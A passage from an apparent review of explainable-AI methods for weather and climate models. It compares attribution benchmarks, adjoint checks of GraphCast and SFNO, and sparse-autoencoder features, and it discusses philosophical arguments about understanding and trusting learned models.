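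*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more about them, with developers able to adjust the amount of disagreement during training. That would spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### An invented climate with known answers

One way to get a correct answer is to invent the system that the network has to learn. Mamalakis and colleagues generated a million artificial maps of sea-surface temperature, each with 458 grid cells. The numbers are departures from the usual temperature for the season, and neighbouring cells vary together as they do in real observations. The team then made up a regional climate response:

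F = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Here xᵢ is the temperature departure in cell i, and Cᵢ is a bent line that passes through zero and changes slope at five points. The response can rise steeply when a cell is warm and hardly fall when it is cool, much as El Niño and La Niña have unequal effects on distant rainfall. Because the formula adds up one term per cell, the true contribution of cell i, measured from a baseline of zero, is Cᵢ(xᵢ), so the correct map is known without anyone having to judge what it should look like.

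After training on 900,000 of the maps, a network with six hidden layers explained slightly more than 99 per cent of the response's variance in the other 100,000. A linear model explained 65 per cent. The network's accuracy matters because the explanation describes the network but is scored against the true contributions, which come from the formula. If the network had learned the formula badly, even a perfect explanation of the network would score poorly.

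Four methods produced maps whose correlation with the truth averaged about 0.8: input times gradient, integrated gradients, the basic LRP rule, and occlusion, which sets one cell to zero and records the change in output. Input times gradient was therefore among the best, although hardly anyone chose it in the study by Krishna and colleagues. The average correlation was almost zero for saliency and for its variant SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes over many noisy copies of the input.

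Saliency can calculate every slope correctly and still score low, because the score compares slopes with contributions. Suppose a cell is 1°C cooler than usual and the response rises by 2 units per degree. The slope is +2, but the cell's contribution is −2. Temperature departures are negative about half the time, so slopes and contributions have opposite signs about half the time, and their correlation averages close to zero. Anyone who reads a saliency map as a map of contributions will therefore get about half the signs wrong, however good the network is.

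The benchmark also exposed a fault that would be hard to spot by eye. In one example, the alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP marked the whole Atlantic as having raised the network's output, although the Atlantic had lowered it. The rule discards negative contributions inside the network, so one might have expected it to leave the Atlantic out. The fault disappeared when the team applied the rule to a linear model, which suggests that the fault gets worse as models become more complicated.

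The winning methods may not score 0.8 on other problems. The benchmark's formula contains no joint effects, such as moisture mattering more when air is rising. When there are joint effects, input times gradient counts them twice, and integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree. The benchmark also defines the correct explanation using a zero baseline, the same one the winning methods used. Finally, the network was trained on a million maps, far more than climate scientists usually have. With fewer maps, it would learn the formula less well, and nobody could tell whether a poor score came from the explanation or from the network.

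Even with a million maps, the best methods scored well below 1. Mamalakis and colleagues expected some gap because no network reproduces the formula exactly. Correlated cells probably widen it, since a network can shift credit from one cell to its neighbour with little loss of accuracy. The same group built a companion benchmark for convolutional networks, which scan an image through a small moving window, in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022). The comparison is again fair only if the network is very accurate, and theirs misclassified less than 1 per cent of the test images.

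### Scoring explanations without a correct answer

Bommer and colleagues doubt that a single correct explanation exists, because each method rests on its own mathematical idea and would need its own truth. They instead list properties that a good explanation should have and score each method on them. Their networks learned from 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 by one physics-based model. To put different measures on one scale, they calculated a skill score:

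skill = (method's score − random map's score) / (perfect score − random map's score)

A skill of 1 means a method is perfect on that measure, and 0 means it does no better than a map of random numbers. The results below are for nine methods on the simpler of the two networks, in which every grid cell connects to every neuron in the first layer.

| Property | Test | Results | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
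| Robustness | Add slight noise to the temperature map. The explanation should barely change. | All methods between 0.85 and 0.93 | Near a threshold, the right explanation may change a lot |
| Faithfulness | Mask the cells that the explanation ranks highest. The prediction should change. | Input times gradient, integrated gradients and basic LRP lead, with up to 0.6. Saliency and its variants come last. | Masked maps are physically impossible |
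| Randomisation | Disturb the network's weights, or explain a different decade. The explanation should change. | With disturbed weights, 0.58 to 0.99, and saliency and its variants lead | Neighbouring decades look alike, so their explanations should too |
| Complexity | Check whether a few cells hold most of the importance. | At most 0.47, with attribution methods slightly ahead | A real climate signal may be spread out |
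| Localisation | Count how many top-ranked cells lie in a region chosen beforehand. | At most 0.33, and LRP with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule leads | The network may not use that region |

The main conflict is between faithfulness and randomisation. Attribution methods do better on faithfulness tests, which mask cells, while sensitivity methods do better on randomisation tests, which disturb the network. No method led on both, so a ranking depends on which property the user cares about more. Bommer and colleagues would use basic LRP for this network because its explanations are faithful and reasonably concise, and would add SmoothGrad to make up for LRP's weaker randomisation score.

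The rankings also depend on the network. When the team repeated the exercise with a convolutional network of similar accuracy, the broad pattern for faithfulness and randomisation held, but the results for the other three properties changed. LRP with the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, which had been best at localisation on the simpler network, came second to last on the convolutional one. A version of LRP that combines different rules for different layers was the most robust method on the convolutional network, but at the expense of faithfulness. So a climate scientist can't simply take the best method from a published table and apply it to another network.

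Robustness is the most questionable of the five demands, because an accurate explanation sometimes has to change sharply when the input changes slightly. In a model that predicts snow depth, for example, extra moisture adds snow at −0.1°C but falls as rain at +0.1°C. An explanation that correctly reflected this difference would score worse on the robustness test. Higgs and colleagues make this objection about climate tipping points, where a small push has a large effect and an unstable explanation may be physically realistic. A method that returned the same map for every input would get a perfect robustness score but explain nothing. The randomisation test exists partly to detect explanations like that, which don't depend on the model.

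The faithfulness test has a different weakness. It measures only whether masking the highlighted cells changes the prediction, although its name suggests a broader check of whether an explanation reflects what the model does. Saliency gives the model's slopes exactly but still scores badly, because the test favors methods that measure contributions. Bommer and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity methods lose this comparison by design. Every method beat the random map in one version of the test, but some sensitivity methods did worse than random in the other.

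Masking also produces impossible weather, the same problem that correlated inputs cause for explanation methods. The prediction may then change mainly because the map is unrealistic, rather than because the masked cells are important. Higgs and colleagues suggest grouping physically linked cells or variables in this test too, and changing them together.

Another way around the problem is to remove inputs and retrain the network. Kim and colleagues, in a study that Higgs and colleagues review, used LRP on a network that forecasts fine-particle air pollution. A small set of inputs received about 80 per cent of the relevance, and a network retrained on that set alone forecast about as well as the original. This shows that the set contains enough information for a good forecast, but the original network may not have used those inputs in the way the explanation described, because a retained input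 may stand in for a correlated one that the team removed.

### References computed from the equations

The Lorenz-63 system, the small model of convection on which Higgs and colleagues compared the methods, has a great advantage as a test: everyone knows its equations. They are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Differentiating them gives the growth of a small disturbance δ to each variable:

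dδx/dt = 10(δy − δx)

dδy/dt = (28 − z)δx − δy − xδz

dδz/dt = yδx + xδy − (8/3)δz

Meteorologists call the second set of equations a tangent-linear model. Running it along the true path from the starting state to the forecast time gives nine sensitivities, one for each pairing of a starting variable with a forecast variable. The equations also show why z matters little near the crossing between the system's two lobes. When x and y are both zero, the terms that link z to the other variables vanish, so a small change in z affects only z.

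Higgs and colleagues turned these nine numbers into a separate reference for each family of methods. They used the sensitivities themselves for saliency. For input times gradient and LRP, they multiplied each sensitivity by the starting value of its variable. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they averaged the sensitivities along the path from the baseline and multiplied the average by the distance travelled. None of these calculations uses the network, so its errors cannot affect the references.

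They compared seven methods with the three references at 500 points. The network's forecasts explain 99.99 per cent of the system's variance.

| Measure of agreement | Method and reference from the same family | From different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of sizes | 0.86 to 0.99 | 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Share of signs that match | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.65 to 0.76 |

The sizes match poorly across families because each family uses the same slopes differently, which is why saliency scored x and y high near the crossing and input times gradient scored them low. A researcher who checked only the signs would miss most of this difference. The correlations leave out the alpha-1-beta-0 rule of LRP, which again behaved unlike the rest of its family. Its correlation with input times gradient was 0.68, compared with 0.95 for two other LRP rules.

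The scores are high partly because each reference uses the same formula as the methods it is used to test. They show that the network learned slopes close to the true ones and that the methods calculate what they are defined to calculate, but not which family of methods a scientist should use. They also explain some of the poor scores in other tests, because a mismatched reference can make a correctly calculated explanation look bad.

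The most surprising result is that, in this system, the network's explanations agreed worst with the references on the lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. They agreed better near the crossing, where the forecasts were less accurate.

This is because small disturbances grow quickly near the crossing, so a network with the wrong slopes would make large errors there, and training would correct it. On the lobes, disturbances stay small, so many wrong slopes lead to nearly the same forecast. Similarly, someone who is quite wrong about how steep a bowl's sides are will still correctly predict that a marble ends up near the bottom.

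To measure this, Higgs and colleagues used the ratio of the strongest to the weakest stretching of small disturbances at each point. This ratio is high near the crossing. For six of the seven methods, explanation error fell as the ratio rose, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80. Forecast error rose weakly with the ratio (correlation 0.23). Part of the pattern may come from their measure of explanation error, which compares the overall direction of two sets of numbers. That direction is easier to get right when one kind of stretching dominates. Still, the result shows that an accurate forecast does not guarantee correct sensitivities, even for a system with three variables and plenty of data.

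### Learned weather models against physics-based ones

Nobody has exact equations for the whole atmosphere, but some physics-based models come with an adjoint, which calculates how much the model's output changes with a small change in each input. Saliency calculates the same thing for a learned model. Because saliency describes the network almost without error, a mismatch between the two results casts doubt on what the network has learned.

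In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) compared a learned model, SFNO, with the adjoint of a physics-based model, COAMPS, for Xynthia, a violent storm that struck western Europe in February 2010. They used each to find which conditions 36 hours earlier had most influenced the storm's winds, measured as kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay. The results were very similar. According to Higgs and colleagues, both sets of maps show the same narrow band of moist air as the main cause of the storm's strengthening, and the patterns for temperature and north–south wind also match closely. The learned model's patterns are somewhat smoother. Baño-Medina and colleagues also let the disturbances that each model identified grow, and found that they had similar effects on the storm.

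SFNO seems unlikely to have matched the physics so closely by chance. But the study covers only one storm and one learned model, and the weather records used to train such models include many storms of this kind.

Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, got a much less favourable result for GraphCast, Google DeepMind's learned weather model. They first checked their calculation of its slopes by computing the same quantity forwards and backwards through the model, and the two results agreed to 15 digits. They then compared GraphCast with MPAS-A, a physics-based model, over six hours on 1 January 2022.

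One test disturbed the west–east wind at a single point in the core of a jet stream. Jet-stream winds should carry such a disturbance away, and in MPAS-A they did. GraphCast carried part of it downstream but left a strong disturbance at the original point. A second test traced the temperature at that point back to conditions six hours earlier.

| Earlier condition | MPAS-A | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
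| Temperature | A wave pattern upstream | Nothing upstream, and a strong signal at the spot itself |
| West–east wind | A smooth pattern upstream | A similar pattern, but noisier, and a strong signal at the spot |
| Humidity | A weak influence upstream | A similar reach, but about ten times stronger |

GraphCast's design may account for some of the signal at the spot. Like many learned weather models, it predicts a change and adds it to the current state, so any disturbance remains after the step unless the network has learned to cancel it. Cancelling a disturbance at a single point helps little in forecasting ordinary weather, where neighbouring points vary together.

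The tenfold difference in humidity is harder to judge because the reference, MPAS-A's adjoint, is incomplete. It covers only the flow that its grid can resolve and leaves out convection and radiation, while GraphCast's slopes include the effects of both. Moisture affects the weather largely by condensing, so the adjoint may well understate its influence. Tian and colleagues knew of this limitation and chose some of their cases to reduce its effect. GraphCast's strongest humidity signals were also mostly above the jet stream, where the air is very dry and the training data contain little variation in moisture from which a network could learn the right slope. The missing temperature pattern is better evidence against GraphCast, since MPAS-A's adjoint does represent the waves that produce it.

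NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned small-scale components, ranked between the two. Its upstream patterns were realistic, but it had noise at several heights, which Tian and colleagues attribute to the learned components. The team's 2026 journal article reports the same faults in both models, according to Higgs and colleagues.

The two comparisons do not contradict each other, because they used different learned models, physics-based references and lead times. They also explained different quantities. Total wind energy over a whole bay averages out noise that remains in the temperature at one point. A study that ran SFNO and GraphCast on the same cases and compared both with the same adjoint would be more conclusive than either comparison.

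GraphCast's sensitivities still contain useful information. Vonich and Hakim (2024) used them to adjust the model's starting conditions for the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, and the ten-day forecast error there fell by more than 90 per cent. Pangu-Weather, another learned model, improved by a similar amount when it started from the same adjusted conditions. Adjustments that only exploited quirks of GraphCast should not have helped another model. However, both models learned from the ERA5 reanalysis, so they may share some quirks.

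Stephen Penny, of the company Sofar Ocean, suspects a more general fault. In slides for an ECMWF workshop in April 2026, he argued that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and similar models learn to predict the average of the possible outcomes, and so learn to damp disturbances that would grow in the real atmosphere. His argument fits GraphCast's missing upstream temperature pattern but does not explain humidity sensitivities that are too strong.

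### What carries over to climate models

Adjoint comparisons are the most direct check for a learned model that steps the atmosphere forward, and they don't require human judgement about what a map should look like. But they cover only hours or days, and Vonich and Hakim note that adjoints work only for short forecasts because they assume that disturbances stay small. Climate policy depends on how averages over decades respond to greenhouse gases, which neither Baño-Medina's team nor Tian's tested. A model could trace a storm to the right band of moist air and still respond wrongly to doubled CO2.

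Many explanations in climate science cannot be checked against an adjoint. For example, no physics-based model takes a temperature map and returns the decade it came from, so the slopes of a network that does this cannot be compared with those of a physical model. Emulators are easier to check, because a modelling group can change one input of the slower model, run it again, and see whether the emulator responds the same way. Each check requires a run of the slower model, which limits how many inputs a group can cover.

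Sometimes the only evidence that an explanation is right is that different methods agree. In a study reviewed by Higgs and colleagues, Ham and colleagues masked patches of global rainfall maps to find which regions a network used to estimate the year's global temperature. The regions matched those identified by SHAP and integrated gradients. This makes it less likely that the pattern comes from one method alone, but SHAP and integrated gradients tend to agree whenever they share a baseline, so the three methods do not provide three independent confirmations.

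Higgs and colleagues call their experiment a best case and say that nobody has yet tested whether operational models' explanations are also worst where their forecasts are best. Tests with invented responses are easier to adapt to other problems. A team can keep its own temperature maps, make up a response with known contributions, train its usual network on it, and see which explanation method recovers those contributions. The test's usefulness depends on how closely the made-up response resembles the real one, so a team that expects joint effects, such as between moisture and rising air, has to include them and decide beforehand how much of each effect to attribute to each variable.

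## Is it enough to know which inputs mattered?

Suppose a team has tested its explanation method thoroughly and is confident that a model's rainfall forecast for Ireland depends mostly on the temperature of the sea to the west. If the forecasts are too wet, the team still can't tell what to repair, because it knows the model's inputs and outputs but not how the model gets from one to the other. The philosopher Ryan O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that this gap matters for trust. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, shown here with an invented example.

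| Kind of understanding | What the scientist knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | How well the model did on a test | Its forecasts for Ireland are 20 per cent too wet |
| Statistical | How the output varies with the inputs | The excess grows when the sea to the west is warm |
| Component-level | Which part of the model causes a success or an error | The part that turns moisture into cloud starts the rain too early |

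Explanation methods, however accurate, supply only statistical understanding. Saliency, integrated gradients and Shapley values all relate a model's output to its inputs and treat everything in between as one function. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards through every layer, but it also ends with a map of how relevant each input was. Benchmark scores for explanations don't go beyond statistical understanding either, since O'Loughlin and colleagues see them as one input–output mapping used to make sense of another.

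O'Loughlin (2026) argues in *Earning Credibility in AI-Driven Climate Science* that scientists who know a model's parts can answer more what-if questions, such as whether a simulation would still become unstable if the developers changed one module. Officials also have more reason to believe scientists who can say when and why a model fails. Other researchers expect more from explanation methods. EGU's *Building Trust in Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Science*, a session at the same 2026 conference, invited work that uses these methods to diagnose a model's biases and failures.

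### How physics-based models earned trust

O'Loughlin and colleagues take their standard from physics-based modelling, where scientists have long traced errors to particular formulas. One of their cases comes from the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which compared atmosphere models from many groups. The heat that such a model sends into and out of the sea surface implies how much heat the ocean must carry, even though the model does not simulate ocean currents. In 1995, Peter Gleckler and colleagues found that the models wrongly implied that the ocean carried heat northwards, away from the pole, in part of the Southern Hemisphere.

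Gleckler's team suspected the clouds because the models were known to disagree about how clouds affect radiation. When they replaced the models' cloud effects with observed ones, kept the rest, and recalculated, the heat now flowed towards the pole. Although the test swapped one set of data for another, O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that it gave more than statistical understanding, because the swapped data came from one identifiable part of the models and a physical link between clouds and ocean heat made sense of the result.

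With a diagnosis like this, modellers know what to work on. In its third assessment report, in 2001, the IPCC could not say whether changes in clouds would add to warming or reduce it. By its sixth, in 2021, it had high confidence that they would add to it. O'Loughlin and colleagues credit part of this progress to better formulas for turbulence in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which now account for how cooling at the top of a cloud stirs the air below.

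### Learned models with a part that someone understands

They give fewer examples from machine learning. In one, a weather model became unstable in forecasts longer than about ten days. It used Fourier transforms, which describe a map as a sum of waves, and its developers came to suspect that these waves were the cause. Sines and cosines suit a flat map whose opposite edges join up, but on a globe they cause problems at the poles. Boris Bonev and colleagues replaced them with waves that fit a sphere, and the resulting model, SFNO, ran stably for up to a year. This is the same model whose sensitivities for storm Xynthia resembled those of a physics-based model. An explanation method would have helped little here, because the fault was in the model's geometry.

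In image generation, for example, David Bau and colleagues found groups of neurons that produce trees or doors, and confirmed their role by switching them off and seeing what vanished from the picture.

The most detailed example is a network that stands in for the cloud formulas of a climate model. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019), in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*, built it so that it cannot create or destroy energy. A small budget shows how. Take a column of air that receives 100 watts per square metre from the surface. The network has to predict how much of this warms the air (W) and how much leaves as radiation (R), and energy is conserved only if

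W + R = 100

Let the true values be W = 10 and R = 90. An ordinary network predicts the two separately and might give 12 and 93. Both are close, but they add up to 105 instead of 100, so the network has added 5 watts that should not exist. That is a serious error in a climate model, because the extra carbon dioxide it is meant to respond to changes the energy balance by only a few watts per square metre.

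In the constrained version, the network predicts only R. A fixed final layer, which training cannot alter, then calculates W = 100 − R. If the network again gives R = 93, the layer returns W = 7. The budget now balances exactly, but W is off by 3 instead of 2. In general,

error in W = −(error in R)

The layer therefore guarantees that the two errors cancel but does not limit their size. Training penalizes errors in both R and W, so the network learns to set R in a way that accounts for its effect on W. Correcting W only after training would lose that benefit.

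The real network balances budgets for energy, water and two kinds of radiation. Its average error was within 3 per cent of the best unconstrained network's. The outputs calculated by subtraction had systematically larger errors, though giving those outputs more weight in training can fix this.

A companion paper, *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (Beucler, Rasp and colleagues, 2019), tested an early version on a simulated ocean-covered planet, first in the climate it was trained on and then with the sea surface 4°C warmer. The paper also tested a softer approach that penalises imbalances during training but doesn't rule them out. The numbers are mean squares, so lower is better.

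| Model | Error, training climate | Imbalance, training climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Imbalance, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 295 | 28 | 747 | 265 |
| Unconstrained network | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Network with a light penalty | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
| Network with a heavy penalty | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Network with conservation layers | 169 | Almost 0 | 567 | Almost 0 |

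The unconstrained network's imbalance of 458 corresponds to roughly 21 watts per square metre in a typical column. In the warmer climate, the imbalance grows from 458 to about 550. The conservation layers remove it completely, and researchers know which part of the network fixed it.

Conservation layers do less for accuracy. The lightly penalised network had smaller errors in both climates even though its budgets don't balance, so exact conservation cannot be the main reason a network does better in a warmer world. The error of the network with conservation layers still more than tripled in the warmer climate. In their later paper, Beucler and colleagues warn that obeying conservation laws does not guarantee good results far outside the training data, for instance in the tropics of a warmer climate.

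O'Loughlin and colleagues accept that a penalty can work as well as conservation layers on tests, but they still prefer the layers and compare the penalty to correcting a simulation's biases after it has run. Their preference seems right for the budget, since the layers make it balance in any climate. But the later network has about 1.3 million adjustable numbers, which determine how much it rains and at what height the air warms. If the rain is wrong, the conservation layers don't show why.

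### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that when a decision deeply affects people's lives, developers should build a model that people can understand from the start. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 items of information about each person, but a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is about as accurate.

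Part of Rudin's argument is that an explanation that matched a model in every case could replace it, while one that matches 90 per cent of the time is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the user can't tell which cases those are. This counts against surrogates such as LIME, which imitate the model, but not against saliency maps, whose slopes can be exactly right. Rudin objects to saliency maps because they show which parts of the input matter to a network but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially identical.

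She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped more, because it exposed mistakes in the data that the team could correct. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that anyone who wants to use a black box must show that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

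How far this carries over to climate science is uncertain. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables of data in which each variable means something, such as age, whereas the cloud network takes in 304 numbers that describe a column of air. In the ocean-planet test, the linear model, the easiest to read, had nearly twice the error of the unconstrained network. A linear model also did far worse than a network on the invented climate of Mamalakis and colleagues. But a linear model is a weak test of what readable models can do, and neither team was trying to find the best one, an attempt that Rudin says many researchers never make. The tiny network that the Global Carbon Budget uses to project the ocean sink suggests that readable models suit some climate tasks quite well.

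Her definition of "interpretable" is also broad, ranging from models that a person can understand in full to models with only a few constraints, including physical ones. Beucler's network therefore counts as slightly interpretable, and climate modellers can ask how much of a model they could make interpretable without losing too much skill.

### Do the parts come apart?

A large network may have no parts that can be understood separately, but the parts of a physics-based model are also hard to separate. A cloud formula changes the winds, and the winds change the moisture that the cloud formula receives at the next step. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg called this "fuzzy modularity" in 2010. Because the parts interact while the model runs, nobody can work out the behaviour of the whole by adding up what each part does alone. Tuning adds to the difficulty, since an adjustment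 to one formula can hide an error in another.

Modellers traced an error in the physics-based model CESM2 to one of its parts, but only after testing the model in a very different climate. CESM2 warmed too much in response to carbon dioxide, and the standard intercomparison runs did not reveal the fault. Jiang Zhu and colleagues discovered it when they simulated the last ice age and the model became unstable. Returning to an older formula for cloud droplets and ice fixed the problem, and modellers then found that the newer formula contained wrong particle concentrations.

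O'Loughlin and colleagues concede the point about fuzzy modularity and claim only that understanding comes in degrees. But physics-based models still differ from neural networks in an important way. Each part of a physics-based model is built to represent a particular process, which scientists can often measure in nature, whereas the parts of a neural network acquire their functions during training.

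Those jobs do not match the network's design very closely. In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) took the internal state of three weather models (GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather) after each processing block and translated it back into a weather map. Almost every block improved the forecast. Early blocks changed broad patterns and later ones added detail, so a modeller could not identify one block that handled clouds or another that handled wind. The stages at either end, which convert maps into internal numbers and back, also did some of the forecasting. In GraphCast, these stages alone cut the mean squared error for most variables to 30–70 per cent of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same.

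### Looking for physical features

If the blocks are not meaningful parts, patterns of activity within them may be. At each of 40,962 points on the globe, GraphCast's internal state is a list of 512 numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on these lists, rewrites each one as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

state ≈ constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Each d is a pattern, called a feature, and each z is its strength at that point. All but 32 of the strengths are zero. Researchers then compare the places where a feature is active with the weather there.

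MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, found features in GraphCast that follow tropical cyclones, long bands of moist air, and the extent of sea ice, which the model never receives as an input. The best cyclone feature had an F1 score of 0.48 against maps on which people had marked cyclones, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. When they repeated the analysis on a copy of GraphCast with random weights, the features mostly marked fixed regions of the globe, so the training data alone don't explain the result.

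They also changed the cyclone feature's strength during forecasts of Hurricane Ida. The storm grew stronger when they raised it and weaker when they lowered it. Wind and pressure stayed in physical balance for moderate changes, though a 50 per cent increase produced a runaway storm. This experiment is better evidence than a matching map because it shows that the feature affects the forecast.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, added the controls that such an experiment needs. In forecasts of seven storms, they turned down a feature associated with convection or one associated with low-level rotation. Compared with the original forecast, the storms' central pressure typically fell by 2.5 hectopascals less with the convection feature turned down, and by 3.0 less with the rotation feature turned down. Turning down unrelated features that were active just as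 often made a difference of less than 0.1 hectopascals.

Turning the features up brought the storms closer to the ERA5 reanalysis, with typical error reductions of 51 and 42 per cent. However, Gu and Last picked the best setting for each storm after seeing the outcome. When they used the other storms to choose the setting, the convection feature gave a typical error of 7.4 hectopascals, compared with 6.4 for the untouched forecast. A simple statistical correction reduced the error to 2.3, so in this case understanding part of the model did not give them the best repair.

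Gu and Last also found that some of GraphCast's features are active at the same points of its internal grid whatever the weather. When they removed one of these, the two-day error in a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns rose by 19 per cent, while removing a feature with similar coverage made almost no difference. Many of the other grid-bound features matter less, but at least some of GraphCast's skill depends on something with no recognisable physical meaning. This makes it harder to check the model by looking for familiar physics.

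The features also depend on the tool that finds them. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionaries on the same layer of GraphCast, each from a different random start. Information about a cyclone's position was always spread over several features, but the features differed between dictionaries, and the best feature's F1 score ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. They caution that a match does not prove that GraphCast uses the feature.

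In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) used a more flexible kind of dictionary on a smaller model, SONNY, and found a feature centred on western Europe that peaked in the heatwave of June 2019. The best match from a standard dictionary lay 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Strengthening Cheon's feature raised the forecast temperature by an average of 1.4°C across Europe. Cheon also describes a circuit of earlier features that drives this one, but the evidence for the circuit is only correlational.

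In April 2026, *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* reported that researchers had not yet applied such methods extensively to AI weather models. All five studies of internal states concern weather models and forecasts of ten days or less. None of them tested whether a cyclone feature that behaves sensibly in 2021 would still do so over an ocean that is 4°C warmer.

### Understanding the model and understanding the climate

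A scientist could understand a model's parts and still learn little about the climate from it. Philosophers have asked what else is needed. In *Understanding climate phenomena with data-driven models*, Knüsel and Baumberger (2020) judge a model on how accurately and how deeply it represents a phenomenon, and on how well scientists can grasp it. These criteria can conflict, since simple climate models are easier to grasp but the most advanced ones are more accurate and go deeper.

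According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, Knüsel and Baumberger think scientists can come to understand a learned model as they do a physics-based one, by altering it until they can roughly anticipate its behaviour. O'Loughlin and colleagues also take the idea that such understanding comes in degrees from Julie Jebeile, Vincent Lam and Tim Räz, who wrote in 2021 about machine learning and the downscaling of climate projections. But they think some alterations are more informative than others, because changing a model's inputs shows what it does, while changing one of its parts can show why it does it.

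The disagreement matters most when conditions change. In the toy atmosphere where updraught always rises in step with moisture, three different rainfall formulas gave identical predictions. A scientist could learn to anticipate all three perfectly in today's weather, yet be badly wrong about two of them once warming changed the link between moisture and updraught. Seeing the formula would show the scientist what the model will do, but it would still take physics and observations to judge whether the real atmosphere will do the same.

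Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, propose that regulators move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding" when they certify AI systems, including parts of climate models. Certifiers would still test performance, but they would also check explanations against physical laws, watch how explanations change in unfamiliar or extreme conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain. After a failure, investigators could trace what went wrong, much as they do after an aircraft accident.

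The paper proposes a framework but does not report a trial of it, and each check would need care in practice. Disagreement between methods and abrupt changes in an explanation are not reliable signs of trouble. GraphCast's grid-bound feature complicates the check against physics. A strict certifier would have to fail the model even though it forecasts well, while a lenient one who looked only for cyclones and moist air would find them and miss the feature. Vinuesa and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and want them validated before anyone relies on them.

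## Can testing stand in for explanation?

GraphCast forecasts the weather well, although part of its skill comes from features with no recognisable physical meaning. A regulator could reject such a model until someone explains it, or accept it because it keeps passing tests. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that a computer simulation's reliability justifies trusting its results, even if nobody can follow how it reached them.

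### Reliable without being understood

A simulation carries out far more steps than a person could check, so nobody can justify its result by following the calculation from start to finish. This applies to physics-based climate models with published equations as well as to neural networks. If trust required such a check, scientists would have to give up both kinds of model.

Durán and Formanek build on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A good cup of coffee from a reliable espresso machine is a reason to expect another tomorrow, but a lucky good cup from a bad machine is not. The owner can know this without knowing how the pump works. In their version for computers, which they call computational reliabilism, a researcher is justified in believing a result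 if a reliable simulation produced it.

They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable.

| Source | What it involves | A climate example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and comparing its results with measurements | Scoring a model on years kept out of its training |
| Robustness | Seeing whether models built in different ways give the same result | Comparing projections from several groups |
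| Track record | Counting past successes and failures | Checking old projections against later temperatures |
| Expert knowledge | Asking people who know the subject | Judging whether a rainfall pattern is plausible |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge the weakest of these by itself, and verification and validation among the strongest. Unlike Goldman, they hold that someone who relies on a test must be able to give reasons for thinking it is reliable. Those reasons may need support too, and Durán and Formanek leave open where the chain ends.

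High accuracy in a test is not enough to justify believing a model's output. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), which extends the theory to machine learning, warns of this with the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs. The network separated people who had been convicted of crimes, or were wanted for them, from everyone else with about 95 per cent accuracy. When Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels and retrained it, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, so the network had not merely memorised the photographs. Yet the shape of a person's mouth does not justify believing that they are a criminal. An accurate explanation of the network's output would not justify that belief either, since it would only list the facial features that the network used.

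For Durán, reliability means tending to be right across a suitable range of cases, and it also depends on sound research practice and scrutiny by a scientific community. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives people "defeasible reasons" to act on a result, meaning reasons that later evidence can overturn.

Climate projections are hard to test across the range of cases they need to cover. A process that is reliable in one situation is likely to be reliable in a similar one, but an atmosphere with twice as much CO2 may not be similar in the ways that matter. Weather forecasters can test their predictions every day, but nobody can check a projection for 2060 until that year, decades after the decisions that relied on it. Testing against the past helps little because, as Beucler and colleagues point out, the historical record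 contains only one slow response to human influence, during which greenhouse gases and other influences changed together.

Gavin Schmidt gives an example of what can go wrong. Tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's, so a model trained on past weather learns to rely on persistence. If someone suddenly warms the ocean in that model, the simulated air may stay much as it was, whereas in a physics-based model the air would warm up.

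### Eight models and a warmer ocean

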